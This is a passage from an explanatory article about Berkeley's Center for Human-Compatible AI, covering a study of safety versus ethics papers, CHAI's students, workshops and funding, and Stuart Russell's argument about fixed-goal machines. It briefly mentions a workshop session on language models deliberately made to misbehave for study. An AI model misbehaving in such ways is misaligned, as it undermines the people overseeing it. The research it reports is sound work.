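The collections have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who use AI to help them write may simply have begun to sound the same.

The way they chose papers affects the result. They classed papers as ethics by venue, but usually classed papers as safety by author. In 2023, for example, Krueger and the CHAI student Micah Carroll helped write a FAccT paper on the harms of increasingly autonomous AI systems. It belongs with ethics because it appeared at FAccT, but could as easily belong with safety because of who wrote it. No second reader checked the labels.

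The study is also of limited use for measuring philosophy's contribution, because it left out philosophy journals and did not record anyone's department. It does show that research communities are divided differently from departments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask which institutions would best help people work across these communities, and suggest joint doctoral programmes as one possibility. They also mention the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found.

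### CHAI after ten years

CHAI lists 20 doctoral students, but the current number is probably lower, since seven started in 2019 or 2020 and some have presumably finished. Three of the 20 began in 2024 and one in 2025, compared with the record six who came to work with Russell and Dragan in autumn 2020. Berkeley also has alignment researchers outside the centre's core faculty, such as Jacob Steinhardt, an affiliate who works in statistics and computer science.

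The centre's interests have widened. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited posters on 15 topics. One topic combined assistance games, which CHAI first became known for, with human-AI collaboration. Others included the safety of language models, AI governance and ethics. The 2025 workshop included a talk on solving large assistance games, in a session on cooperation, and a separate session on language models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. CHAI's research fellows include a political scientist, Brian Judge, who works on AI policy.

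Russell still makes the argument he began with. InternetUA reports that in October 2026 he again compared a machine with a fixed goal to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He thinks such machines worked well enough in laboratories, where a robot could do little except move around and greet visitors, but become dangerous once they can act in the wider world. He also rejects the idea that engineers could align a system once and then leave it to run. He told The Information "I think it's about time" when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

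CHAI's future funding is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's second large grant to the centre, of more than $11 million, was for five years from 2021, so it was due to end in about 2026. Without such money, CHAI would keep its professors, because Berkeley and the other universities pay them, but it would have more difficulty replacing its postdocs and staff.
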